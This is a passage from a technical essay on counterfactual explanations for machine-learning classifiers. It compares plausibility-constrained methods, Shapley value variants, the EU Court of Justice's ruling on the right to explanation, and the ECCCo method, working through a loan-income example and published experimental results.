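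An on-manifold counterfactual is closer to "if you had been someone who earned £45,000, this is probably what your record would have looked like" than to "if you get a rise to £45,000, this is what will happen". The first reading fits a density threshold only loosely, because the threshold just requires the new profile to be common enough. A threshold that keeps the central 95% of people gave (0.5, −0.59), which matches no row of the table.

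Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend interventions for recourse, because advice to earn $5,000 more is accurate about the resulting decision only if it allows for the extra income's effects on features such as savings. They recommend backtracking for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision. They also cite psychological research in which people tended to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event but mostly didn't when asked about its effects. An applicant who wants to know what to do next is thinking about effects, and so may misread an on-manifold counterfactual as a forecast.

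For backtracking, the unknown is how to compare one set of background conditions with another. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, stress that data about the actual world can't determine this. They let the analyst choose which background conditions may change. In the second model of the income example, backtracking also gives (0.5, −1) if the cost of living has to stay fixed.

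They applied this to census records and a classifier that predicts high incomes. Even when only the background conditions for education could change, working hours rose in about 77% of the successful counterfactuals and occupation changed in about 63%, because both depend on education in their model. These results rely on a causal diagram that they borrowed from earlier work and don't claim to have verified. When they required the new education conditions to be much closer to the old ones, the average chance of a favourable prediction fell from 7.6% to 3.2%.

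*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) extends backtracking to neural generative models and shows that some existing methods for counterfactual explanations are a special case of its method. These methods could therefore be described as backtracking without the causal model.

### Checking against how people really changed

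Records of the same people at different times give more direct evidence of which changes are possible. In *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, Asemota and Hooker (2024) use "plausible" for changes that reality allows and "achievable" for changes that a particular person can make. They argue that recourse needs a counterfactual that this applicant could become, whereas density shows only that the counterfactual could be some observed person.

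Their measure compares the proposed change with changes that really happened. If $D_i$ is the change in person $i$'s record between two dates, the longitudinal distance from a factual $x$ to a counterfactual $x'$ is

$$L(x,x')=\min_{|I|=s}\;\frac1s\sum_{i\in I}\bigl\lVert (x'-x)-D_i\bigr\rVert$$

The measure is the average gap between the proposed change and the $s$ most similar recorded changes. The calculation divides each feature by how much it usually changes, so altering a feature that rarely changes adds a large penalty.

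Suppose the lender in the income example has records of three earlier customers, whose income and spending changed by (1.5, 0.1), (1.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2). With $s=2$ and no rescaling, moving to the closest counterfactual, a change of (1.5, 0), scores about 0.21. Moving to (0.5, 0.5), a change of (1.5, 1.5), scores 1.30. Lower scores are better, so the closest counterfactual is strongly preferred even though it is off the manifold, because the customers who got large pay rises hardly changed their spending.

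Asemota and Hooker first tested the measure on hospital records taken at admission and four hours later. A random forest predicted which patients would develop acute respiratory failure, and DiCE generated ten counterfactuals for each patient the forest flagged. When DiCE could change any of the 1,350 features, about half the counterfactuals altered something immutable, such as religion or hospital ward, and 74% had distances so large that they must have changed a feature that never changed in the records. Fewer than a third of patients received a counterfactual made up entirely of changes seen at least once in the records.

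When DiCE could change only the vital signs, all its counterfactuals passed this test, but it found them for only 120 of the 229 patients. The four-hour interval makes the test very strict, since few things other than vital signs can change so quickly. A lender comparing records two years apart would find many more changes possible.

In the second test, the classifier predicted whether someone earned above a threshold. The test used census records, which contain no histories, so Asemota and Hooker simulated histories in which people grew older and some gained qualifications or swapped careers with someone of similar education. They ran two genetic searches, one for small changes to few features and the other for small changes with a low longitudinal distance.

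| | Ordinary, $30,000 | Longitudinal, $30,000 | Ordinary, $50,000 | Longitudinal, $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of counterfactuals that were valid | 96% | 90% | 93% | 53% |
| People with no valid counterfactual | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| Counterfactuals changing an immutable feature | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are less impressive than they look, because the simulation never changed features such as race or nationality. In the rest of the table, requiring familiar changes had a small downside when 44% of people were above the threshold and a much larger one when only 24% were. Neither experiment included a method that keeps counterfactuals in dense regions, so they don't show how often those methods propose changes that nobody has made.

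Historical records can also mislead, because they show that a change happened but not whether the person chose it or how difficult it was. The measure also leaves out where each change started, so the record of a nurse who became a doctor could make becoming a doctor look possible for someone with no medical training. Asemota and Hooker suggest that future work take the person's current features into account.

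### Applicants in sparse regions

A density threshold can exclude a disproportionate share of a small group. Suppose one person in 20 in the income example lives rent-free with relatives and spends three standard deviations less than others on the same income. On the plot, this group forms an oval cloud of the same shape as everyone else's, but lower and with one-nineteenth the density. A threshold that keeps the central 95% of the majority keeps only about 5% of this group.

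An applicant from this group at (−1, −4) matches the original applicant except for lower spending. The classifier would approve them at (0.5, −4), but none of the group's approved profiles lies in a dense enough region to pass the threshold. The nearest approved profile that passes is (0.5, −0.59), in the majority group. To reach it, this applicant would have to raise their spending by 3.41, compared with 0.41 for the original applicant, even though the classifier ignores spending. If FACE applied the same threshold to its targets, it would probably return nothing, because no chain of close neighbours crosses the gap between the groups.

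With a separate threshold for each group, the increase would be 0.41 for both applicants. But the lender would have to know each applicant's group, which it may not be able to record if the groups differ in religion or ethnicity. The local outlier factor avoids much of the problem without this information.

Asemota and Hooker warn that if a model uses ethnicity, density constraints may give worse explanations to ethnic minorities. They don't measure this gap, but they describe two people from the census test with the $50,000 threshold. The longitudinal search found no valid counterfactual for a 33-year-old Black woman working for the federal government. The ordinary search first suggested changing her race to white, her marital status to married, and her family role to "husband", while leaving her gender as female. Its second suggestion was that she marry and come from Scotland. For a 37-year-old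 white man, the longitudinal search suggested more education, and in one case a job in the armed forces.

Two people can't establish a pattern, and data density isn't the main cause here. Asemota and Hooker explain that women and Black people earn less on average in these data and that the model relies on those differences. If approval depends on things a person can't change, a search restricted to achievable changes may correctly find nothing. The lender should then report that result, because a different search method won't solve the problem. The low success rates De Toni and colleagues found for FACE are for people with low scores, not for particular social groups.

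In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) used images and text to measure how a case's position affects the search for a counterfactual. They converted each input into a list of numbers with a pretrained network, trained a linear classifier on those numbers, and searched within a fixed distance for a point with a different label. They then tried to predict success from the case's distance to the decision boundary and its distance to the 20th nearest case of the target class. The second distance indicates how much nearby data support the new label.

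Distance to the boundary predicted success much better than the model's accuracy did, and adding local support improved the predictions further. This suggests that two applicants with the same score could have different prospects if one is further from any approved customer. However, local support may partly compensate for weaknesses in the prediction method. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to the boundary already determines how far a point has to move to change the label.

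Gemou and colleagues also distinguished label changes that ended near real cases of the new class from those that ended in sparse areas, and the proportion of each varied between models. On handwritten digits, two networks whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point had success rates 65 points apart. Success also varied considerably between classifiers trained on the same data from different random starting values. If loan models behave similarly, chance during training could partly determine whether someone in a sparse region gets a counterfactual at all.

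## The argument that plausibility explains the data, not the model

The applicant at (−1, −4) in the previous section lives rent-free with relatives and spends very little. To reach an approved profile that passes the density threshold, this applicant would have to raise their spending by 3.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for the original applicant at (−1, −1), even though the lender's classifier ignores spending. Critics of plausibility think this happens because the explanation now describes the lender's customers instead of the classifier, not because the threshold was badly chosen. Altmeyer and colleagues make this complaint about methods that use an auxiliary model. They argue that because these methods rely on the auxiliary model to learn what a realistic case looks like, the counterfactuals can seem sensible without describing how the classifier behaves.

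The argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of a decision should report how the classifier's output depends on its inputs.
2. A plausibility requirement adds content from an auxiliary model or some other estimate of the data.
3. That content can dominate the explanation.
4. The person who receives the explanation can't tell the two kinds of content apart.

Plausibility requirements are meant to add information from the data, and nobody disputes that they do. The argument depends on how much they add and on whether an explanation has to be about the model alone.

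### The income example, method by method

The lender's classifier approves anyone with an income of at least 0.5. For the applicant at (−1, −1), the methods in the earlier sections give these results:

| Method | New income | New spending | Rise in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Density threshold, central 95% of people | 0.5 | −0.59 | 0.41 |
| Reconstruction penalty, weight 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
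| Prototype, weight 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Lowest-cost straight path, weighted by density | 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| Mahalanobis distance, or an ideal normalizing flow | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Straight line to the average approved applicant | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The new income is the same in every row because the classifier determines it. The classifier's decision does not depend on spending, so it has no influence on the last column. With the variational autoencoder, half of the total change is in a feature that the classifier does not use. Settings matter as well as methods, and changing only the density threshold gave rises ranging from 0.15 to 0.88.

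Suppose the lender keeps its classifier but has different customers, whose income and spending have a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance would then give (0.5, −1.75), and the lender would tell the same applicant to spend less instead of more. The closest counterfactual would still be (0.5, −1).

The closest counterfactual also depends on the distance measure, which somebody has to choose and which isn't part of the model. In the experiment by Wachter and colleagues, a poor choice gave law students impossible grades. But if the distance adds up the changes to each feature, the closest counterfactual never changes a feature that the classifier ignores, because undoing such a change would shorten the distance without affecting the decision. Plausibility methods don't guarantee this, because undoing the change in spending can take the profile out of the dense region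 or, with the Mahalanobis distance, move it further from the factual.

An applicant who received a counterfactual from the variational autoencoder couldn't tell whether spending mattered to the lender. For this lender, the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.5). For the lender in an earlier section, whose model approves anyone whose income and spending average at least 0.49, it is (0.49, 0.49). Yet if the applicant's spending stayed at −1, an income of 0.5 would be enough for the first lender, while the second would require 1.98. The closest counterfactuals in straight-line distance reveal this difference, since they are (0.5, −1) for the first lender and (0.49, 0.49) for the second.

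A lender could solve much of this problem by returning each changed feature to its original value and running the classifier again. For the first lender, restoring the original spending gives (0.5, −1), which the classifier still approves, so the explanation can mark the change in spending as unnecessary. For the second lender, it gives (0.49, −1), which the classifier refuses. (If two changes can substitute for each other, the lender also has to test them together.)

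This test relies on the classifier's output at an off-manifold point, and supporters of plausibility distrust such outputs. But the lender uses the point only to find out what the classifier responds to and doesn't recommend it to anyone.

### Turning a nine into a seven

The handwritten nine from the first section is a harder case, because nobody can read the classifier's rule from a formula. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a simple neural network that classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly, and did nothing to make it resistant to adversarial changes. They turned the nine into a seven with three methods.

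As the first section described, the Wachter search barely changed the image. Schut and colleagues' method, which uses no auxiliary model and looks for inputs the classifier is confident about, produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space, produced a much more plausible image. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven.

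Researchers often judge explanations by their fidelity, meaning how well they reproduce the model's predictions. Every valid counterfactual has full fidelity because the classifier gives it the desired label. So researchers cannot use either fidelity or validity to tell which counterfactual image best describes what the classifier has learned.

The REVISE image looks most like a seven because the autoencoder learned that shape from real digits, and it could have supplied the same shape for a very different classifier. The Wachter image shows that a few faint changes are enough to make this particular network classify an image as a seven. It doesn't show all of the network's behaviour, since a network with over 90% accuracy must also recognise most ordinary sevens.

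Altmeyer and colleagues' larger experiments indicate how weak the link between realism and the model can be. For each counterfactual, they measured the average distance to real cases of the desired class and to inputs that the classifier treats as typical of that class. Lower is better for both.

| Data and classifier | Distance to real cases, Wachter → REVISE | Distance to the classifier's typical inputs, Wachter → REVISE |
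|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit, ordinary networks | 0.95 → 0.63 | 4.10 → 4.09 |
| California housing, ordinary networks | 1.13 → 0.58 | 4.04 → 3.96 |
| California housing, networks that also learned to generate data | 0.99 → 0.59 | 1.71 → 1.39 |

With ordinary networks, REVISE brought the counterfactuals much closer to real cases but hardly any closer to what the classifier had learned. With networks that had also learned to generate realistic data, it brought them closer to both. The critics' argument therefore applies most strongly to classifiers that have learned the data poorly, because a realistic counterfactual is more likely to reflect a classifier that has learned the data well.

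### What an auditor loses

An auditor wants to know whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and may not care whether a counterfactual describes a person who could exist. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which most of the Covid-19 cases came from one hospital and carried its watermark. A model could score very well on those data by detecting the watermark.

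They use the example to discuss methods that highlight the important parts of an image, but it also applies to counterfactuals. For a scan that such a model classified as Covid-19, the closest counterfactual would change the watermark but not the lungs, which would reveal that the model relies on the watermark. Few real scans show infected lungs without a watermark, so a realistic counterfactual would probably change the lungs as well. A doctor who saw it could easily conclude that the classification was based on the lungs.

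Two counterfactuals from earlier sections, both useless as advice, would be valuable to an auditor. One suggested that a woman in the census data change her family role to "husband" and stay female. This suggests that the entry "husband" itself raises the model's score, but does not prove it, because the same counterfactual also changed her race and marital status. A search restricted to realistic profiles would avoid that combination. The other advised a borrower to have more payments 60 to 89 days late, which probably exposed a weight with the wrong sign. The autoencoder's counterfactual for the same borrower looked sensible and did not reveal the error.

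Zhou and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should sometimes be implausible, to draw attention to how the model behaves. Their example of an implausible but valid counterfactual is a glowing restaurant review in which the only change is a misspelling of "restaurant". If a single typo could turn a classifier's verdict negative, its owner would want to know. Their experiments found a real case of this kind in a classifier of film reviews. They used a method that measures a word's importance by masking words, and masking common words such as "the" left ungrammatical sentences, which the classifier tended to judge more negatively.

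However, an auditor can't rely on unrealistic inputs alone. In the tax example from the second section, only the realistic counterfactual revealed the bank's discrimination. An auditor should therefore run both kinds of search and investigate any large difference between the results.

### What supporters of plausibility can reply

A plausible counterfactual is still valid, so it is a true statement about the model. The lender can correctly tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of 0.5 and spending of 0.5. This doesn't imply that both changes were necessary.

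But people usually assume that an explanation mentions something because it matters. If a doctor says you will recover if you take antibiotics and wear a green jumper, the statement may be true, but you would reasonably wonder why the doctor mentioned the jumper. Truth is also a very low standard. Zhou and colleagues point out that you can find a valid counterfactual for the restaurant review just by looking up a negative review in the training data, such as "Rude service!" That review is realistic but reveals almost nothing about how the classifier processed the original.

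Supporters also have a much better reply, which is that the model's behaviour on cases that never occur doesn't matter to the applicant. Two models that give the same output for every possible person treat everybody identically, so a refused applicant has little reason to care which one the lender uses. If tax is always exactly 40% of income, no real decision can reveal whether the model uses income or tax. An explanation that depends on which one it uses only describes how somebody wrote the formula.

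The reply is weaker when a combination is rare but possible, as (0.5, −1) is. The two lenders compared above disagree on about 6% of people, and for those people the lender's choice of model matters a great deal. An applicant who gets a pay rise and keeps their old spending habits could become one of them.

The third reply challenges the premise that an explanation should only be about the model. Some people want a comparison with realistic cases. A debt adviser may want to know what successful applicants with a similar history usually look like. A doctor who uses the model only to study a disease may want to compare a high-risk patient with a realistic healthier one. For them, the features that change together are part of the answer, and a profile like (0.5, −1) is a poor answer.

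An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may be comparing themselves with real customers who got the loan, but could equally be asking which of their details led the model to refuse them. The lender should therefore make clear which question the counterfactual answers.

### The same dispute over Shapley values

Researchers have had almost the same argument about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that went into it. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every possible order of joining. In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is the earnings.

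To calculate the shares, one needs the model's output when only some features are known. Let $S$ be the set of known features, $x_S$ their values for this person, and $\bar S$ the remaining features. There are two main ways to fill in the rest:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The interventional version, on the left, draws the unknown features from the whole population regardless of the known values, so it can combine a low income with very high spending. The observational version draws them from people who share the known values, which keeps the combinations realistic.

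In the income example, suppose the lender's score equals the applicant's income. The applicant scores −1 and the average score is 0, so the two shares must add up to −1. The interventional version assigns −1 to income and 0 to spending.

In the observational version, the expected income given only the applicant's spending of −1 is −0.9, so if spending joins first, it gets −0.9 and income gets the remaining −0.1. If income joins first, it gets −1 and spending gets nothing. The averages are −0.55 for income and −0.45 for spending, so a feature that the model does not use gets 45% of the total attribution.

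*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example, with two features that are always equal, to show that a feature the model ignores can get half the credit. The paper concludes that the interventional version is right. It distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the numbers the algorithm receives. Explaining the algorithm only requires asking what happens when those numbers change, which takes no theory of how income affects spending in the real world.

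"Intervention" therefore means something different here than in the previous section, where an intervention raised a person's income and allowed their spending to follow. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses that real-world meaning. For a score based only on income, its approach would give spending a share of 0, whether income drives spending or the cost of living drives both, because changing someone's spending doesn't raise their income. But a causal approach can credit a feature the model doesn't use if that feature affects one it does use. If the score used only spending and income drove spending, income would get 45% of the credit.

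Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is best in general. They trained a linear model to predict who would die within five years, using health data on 25,535 people but leaving out body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features the model uses. They note that this could help detect indirect reliance on a sensitive feature that somebody has deliberately removed.

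Their loan experiment favoured the interventional version. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the population average in that order. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted odds of default far more. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the effect of setting it to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

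Chen and colleagues' genetic experiment favoured the observational version. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a type of linear model that tends to select only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist searching for those genes wants to understand the disease, not which genes this model selected.

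Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make a stronger case for realistic combinations in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a neural network on census data to predict high incomes, then adjusted it to suppress its reliance on sex. The two networks still made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero. The observational values were similar for both networks, which the researchers see as evidence that interventional values can hide bias. However, sex can also get observational credit merely because it is correlated with a legitimate feature, so an observational value alone can't distinguish hidden discrimination from ordinary correlation.

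They also tested a model that detects outliers, using artificial data with 20 features that normally agree. In each outlier, the first five features disagreed with the rest, so a correct explanation should have given those five the highest values. The interventional version failed about a quarter of the time when the data had very little noise and about two-thirds of the time when it had more. The observational version failed far less often. The interventional version mixes features from different cases, which creates artificial outliers, and the model's outputs for these distort the result. So explanations that use realistic combinations can describe a model better when the model responds to the relationships between features.

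But another result from Frye and colleagues supports the critics. As a classifier approaches the true probabilities, its observational value function becomes

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)\to p(y\mid x_S)$$

which is simply the true probability of outcome $y$ given the known features. The classifier no longer appears in it. They confirmed the connection with a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten other features, such as the use of other drugs. Its observational values agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature when they trained a separate forest for every combination. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage because it shows which features carry useful information, but it is also exactly what critics mean by explaining the data. Artelt and Hammer's proof that a plausible counterfactual sometimes doesn't depend on the choice of classifier raises the same concern.

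Later work hasn't settled the matter. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the choice as an ongoing debate. It adds that a drawback of the observational version is that it requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Auxiliary models create the same difficulty for counterfactuals. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial, but it lists Frye and colleagues as using the interventional version, the opposite of what they recommend.

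The comparison with counterfactuals partly holds. In both disputes, someone changes part of a model's input and must decide what to do with the rest, and following the data can give a role to a feature that the model ignores. The same correlation of 0.9 produces both the 0.45 share for spending and the 1.35 rise in spending under the Mahalanobis distance.

However, Shapley values divide a fixed total, so any credit given to spending is taken from income. The observational version understates the importance of income, whereas a plausible counterfactual still shows the full rise of 1.5 and adds a change in spending. A share of −0.45 also suggests that spending contributed to the score, which is false if "contributed" means that the model used it. The counterfactual's statement that the lender would have approved (0.5, 0.35) is true. The critics' complaint is therefore more serious for observational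 Shapley values than for plausible counterfactuals.

Unrealistic inputs also pose different risks for the two methods. An interventional Shapley value averages the outputs for many artificial combinations that nobody examines individually, while a counterfactual is a single profile that anyone can inspect. But the Shapley combinations are random, and a few strange outputs may hardly affect their average. A search for the closest counterfactual returns the nearest approval it finds, even if that lies in a small region where the model behaves oddly, so one strange output can determine the whole counterfactual.

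### What the EU Court of Justice requires

Wachter and colleagues thought that the GDPR gave people no binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that it does. The case concerned a woman whose mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

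The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must allow her to understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it.

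The judgment also mentions something very like a counterfactual. It says the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. So a counterfactual may be acceptable, but it isn't required. The Court doesn't address whether the altered data must be realistic or whether the other features should stay fixed.

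The judgment partly supports the critics. In the income example, the procedure the lender actually applied did not use other customers' spending habits. If the lender gives the applicant only (0.5, 0.35), the applicant may wrongly conclude that the model used their spending. That would make the decision harder to contest, because the applicant might spend their time disputing a figure that had no effect on it.

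The closest counterfactual doesn't fully meet the requirement either. It leaves spending unchanged, but that doesn't prove the model ignored spending. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release about the case, says that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. No single counterfactual can show this for every feature.

Methods that return real customers' records face another obstacle. If an explanation contains other people's protected data, the company must submit the data to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

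A lender could still use an invented but realistic counterfactual. To satisfy the Court, it would probably also have to state plainly which features the model used. It would be wise to say which of the changes the model required.

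## Taking plausibility from the classifier itself

Critics object that the realism in a plausible counterfactual comes from an auxiliary model. One response is to search instead for profiles that the classifier itself treats as typical of approved applicants. If the classifier has learned what those applicants look like, the counterfactual should be realistic. If it hasn't, the counterfactual may look strange, which helps reveal that the classifier has learned them poorly.

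### Points where the classifier is certain

Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, start from Bayes' rule:

$$p(x'\mid y^+)\;\propto\;p(y^+\mid x')\,p(x')$$

Any classifier that outputs probabilities supplies the first factor, the probability of the desired class. Estimating the second factor, how common the profile is, normally requires an auxiliary model. Schut and colleagues instead use a measure of the classifier's uncertainty.

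A classifier's predictions can be uncertain in two ways. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a shortage of data, so it should be high where the training set had few cases. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from mixed outcomes, as when similar loan applicants sometimes repay and sometimes don't. A counterfactual with low epistemic uncertainty should be realistic, and one with low aleatoric uncertainty should be unambiguous, unlike an image that could be either a 4 or a 9.

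To capture both kinds of uncertainty, they train an ensemble of networks and average their probabilities. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree where they had little. The average can only be close to 1 if nearly all the networks give probabilities close to 1, so a search that maximises it reduces both uncertainties without a separate penalty for realism. Each step of the search takes the feature with the largest effect on the loss and changes it by a fixed amount. The search stops when the average probability is high enough.

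The income example shows why disagreement helps. Suppose the ensemble consists of the two lenders' models from the previous section, one using income alone and the other the average of income and spending. They disagree about (0.5, −1), and the closest point that both approve is (0.5, 0.48), which is among real applicants.

With a single model, searching for high certainty can produce a less plausible counterfactual. Suppose the lender's classifier gives an approval probability of 50% at an income of 0.5 and 95% at 1.25, regardless of spending. A search for 95% certainty returns (1.25, −1). Only about one person in 300,000 lies that far out, compared with one in 290 for the closest counterfactual. An ensemble would do no better if all its members ignored spending.

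The method therefore assumes that the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the cases it assigns to a class with 95% probability belong to that class. It also needs the probabilities to become less extreme away from the data, where nobody can check them. This probably explains why the method produced an adversarial-looking seven in the previous section, where the classifier was a single ordinary network.

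In their tests, Schut and colleagues used ensembles and compared their method with the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise. Schut's method had better (lower) IM1 scores on handwritten digits (0.98 against 1.12), breast tumours (0.89 against 2.81) and Boston house prices (0.85 against 2.55). On the tumour and house price data, it made changes to the inputs that were about twice as large.

This is weak evidence of realism, because IM1 can give an off-manifold point such as (0.5, −1) a better score than an ordinary one. The prototype method also scored far worse on the tumours than the 0.94 its designers reported, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy. On the digits, IM1 improved as they added networks, up to about ten, and when they also trained the networks on adversarial examples.

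*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Its search lowers epistemic uncertainty from the start, but lowers aleatoric uncertainty only once the desired class has a probability of at least 50%. It also accounts for the uncertainty in a small ball around the candidate. This could stop the search from treating a confident guess in a region without data as knowledge, but only if the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is reliable there.

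### How ECCCo works

Altmeyer and colleagues look for inputs that are typical according to the classifier, as well as ones it classifies with certainty. They call a counterfactual faithful if

$$x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. This is their definition of plausibility with the true distribution replaced by the one the classifier has learned, and again it has to mean a likely draw.

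A classifier normally outputs the probability of a class given an input, not the probability of an input given a class. To get from one to the other, they use an idea from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. A neural classifier first computes a number for each class, its logit $f_y(x)$, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

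$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The same logits can also define a joint distribution over inputs and classes:

$$p_\theta(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For a fixed class, the density of an input is proportional to $e^{f_y(x)}$. The energy of an input is the negative logit, $\mathcal E_\theta(x\mid y^+)=-f_{y^+}(x)$, so inputs with low energy are typical of class $y^+$ under this density.

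The method, ECCCo (short for "energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals"), minimises

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x',y^+)+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,\mathcal E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the prediction loss and the distance from the factual, as in the Wachter search. The energy term pulls the candidate towards inputs the classifier scores as typical. The last term penalises uncertainty, measured using conformal prediction, which returns a set of reasonable labels for each input instead of just one.

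To set this up, the lender keeps back some past cases and scores how badly the classifier's output fits each one's true label. It then finds a cut-off that, say, 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new profile, the set contains every label whose score is within the cut-off. A clear case might get only "approve", while a borderline one gets both "approve" and "refuse". The penalty is

$$\Omega(x')=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_y C_y(x')-\kappa\Bigr)$$

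where $C_y(x')$ is a smooth measure, between 0 and 1, of whether label $y$ belongs in the set, and $\kappa$ is 0 or 1. With $\kappa=1$, only sets with more than one label incur a penalty.

This works with a single network instead of an ensemble. But conformal prediction guarantees its error rate only for new cases from the same population as the held-back ones. At (1.25, −1), a confident classifier could still return only "approve", and the penalty would be zero.

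To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate examples of what the classifier treats as typical. They start from a random input and repeatedly take a small, noisy step towards lower energy:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x\mathcal E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j$$

Here $\epsilon_j$ sets the step size and $r_j$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. (The published formula omits the gradient symbol $\nabla_x$.) The noise spreads the samples out roughly according to the density, whereas the steps alone would lead only to points of lowest energy. The match becomes exact only with infinitely many, infinitely small steps.

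Unfaithfulness is the average distance from a counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real cases of the desired class. ECCCo doesn't generate samples during its search, because it only has to lower the candidate's energy.

### What the experiments found

The table adds three methods to the previous section's California housing results for the Wachter search and REVISE. The classifiers form two ensembles, one of ordinary networks and one of joint energy models, which also learn to generate realistic inputs. ECCCo+ is the version of ECCCo that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. Lower values are better throughout the table.

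| Method | Ordinary networks, unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks, implausibility | Joint energy models, unfaithfulness | Joint energy models, implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut and colleagues | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

With ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were 9% closer to the classifier's samples than the Wachter search's counterfactuals were, but 72% further from real cases. A faithful method should produce unrealistic counterfactuals when the classifier's samples are unrealistic, as these samples were. REVISE's counterfactuals were on average 0.58 from real cases and 3.96 from the samples, so the samples must be at least 3.38 from real cases on average.

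But ECCCo's own counterfactuals were still a distance of 3.69 from the samples. They resembled neither real cases nor what the classifier treats as typical, so they would be poor advice and only a rough guide to how the classifier behaves.

With joint energy models, REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo (1.39 against 1.40) and slightly more plausible. An auxiliary model therefore doesn't have to reduce faithfulness if the classifier has learned the data well. ECCCo+ was the most faithful method, although it takes its search directions from the data rather than the classifier.

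The energy term accounted for almost all of the reduction in unfaithfulness. Removing the conformal penalty changed unfaithfulness by only 0.01 for either ensemble, while removing the energy term raised it to 4.03 and 1.70, almost the same as with the Wachter search.

On handwritten digits, unfaithfulness barely differed between the methods. With a simple network, it ranged from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE, while ECCCo had by far the worst implausibility, 0.420 against REVISE's 0.301. ECCCo+ scored slightly worse than REVISE on implausibility, yet Altmeyer and colleagues thought its images looked much better, so either their visual judgment or the implausibility measure must be a poor guide to realism here.

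### "If and only if"

Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals "if and only if" the classifier has learned plausible explanations of the data. The averages support a weaker claim, that ECCCo's counterfactuals tend to be more plausible when the classifier has learned the data better.

"Only if" is too strong because a counterfactual can be plausible just by being close to an ordinary applicant. In the income example, the applicant at (0.3, 0.9) needs only 0.2 more income, which moves them to (0.5, 0.9), and about half the population lies at least that far out. A search with a small energy weight could return that point even if the classifier had learned nothing about how income and spending are related.

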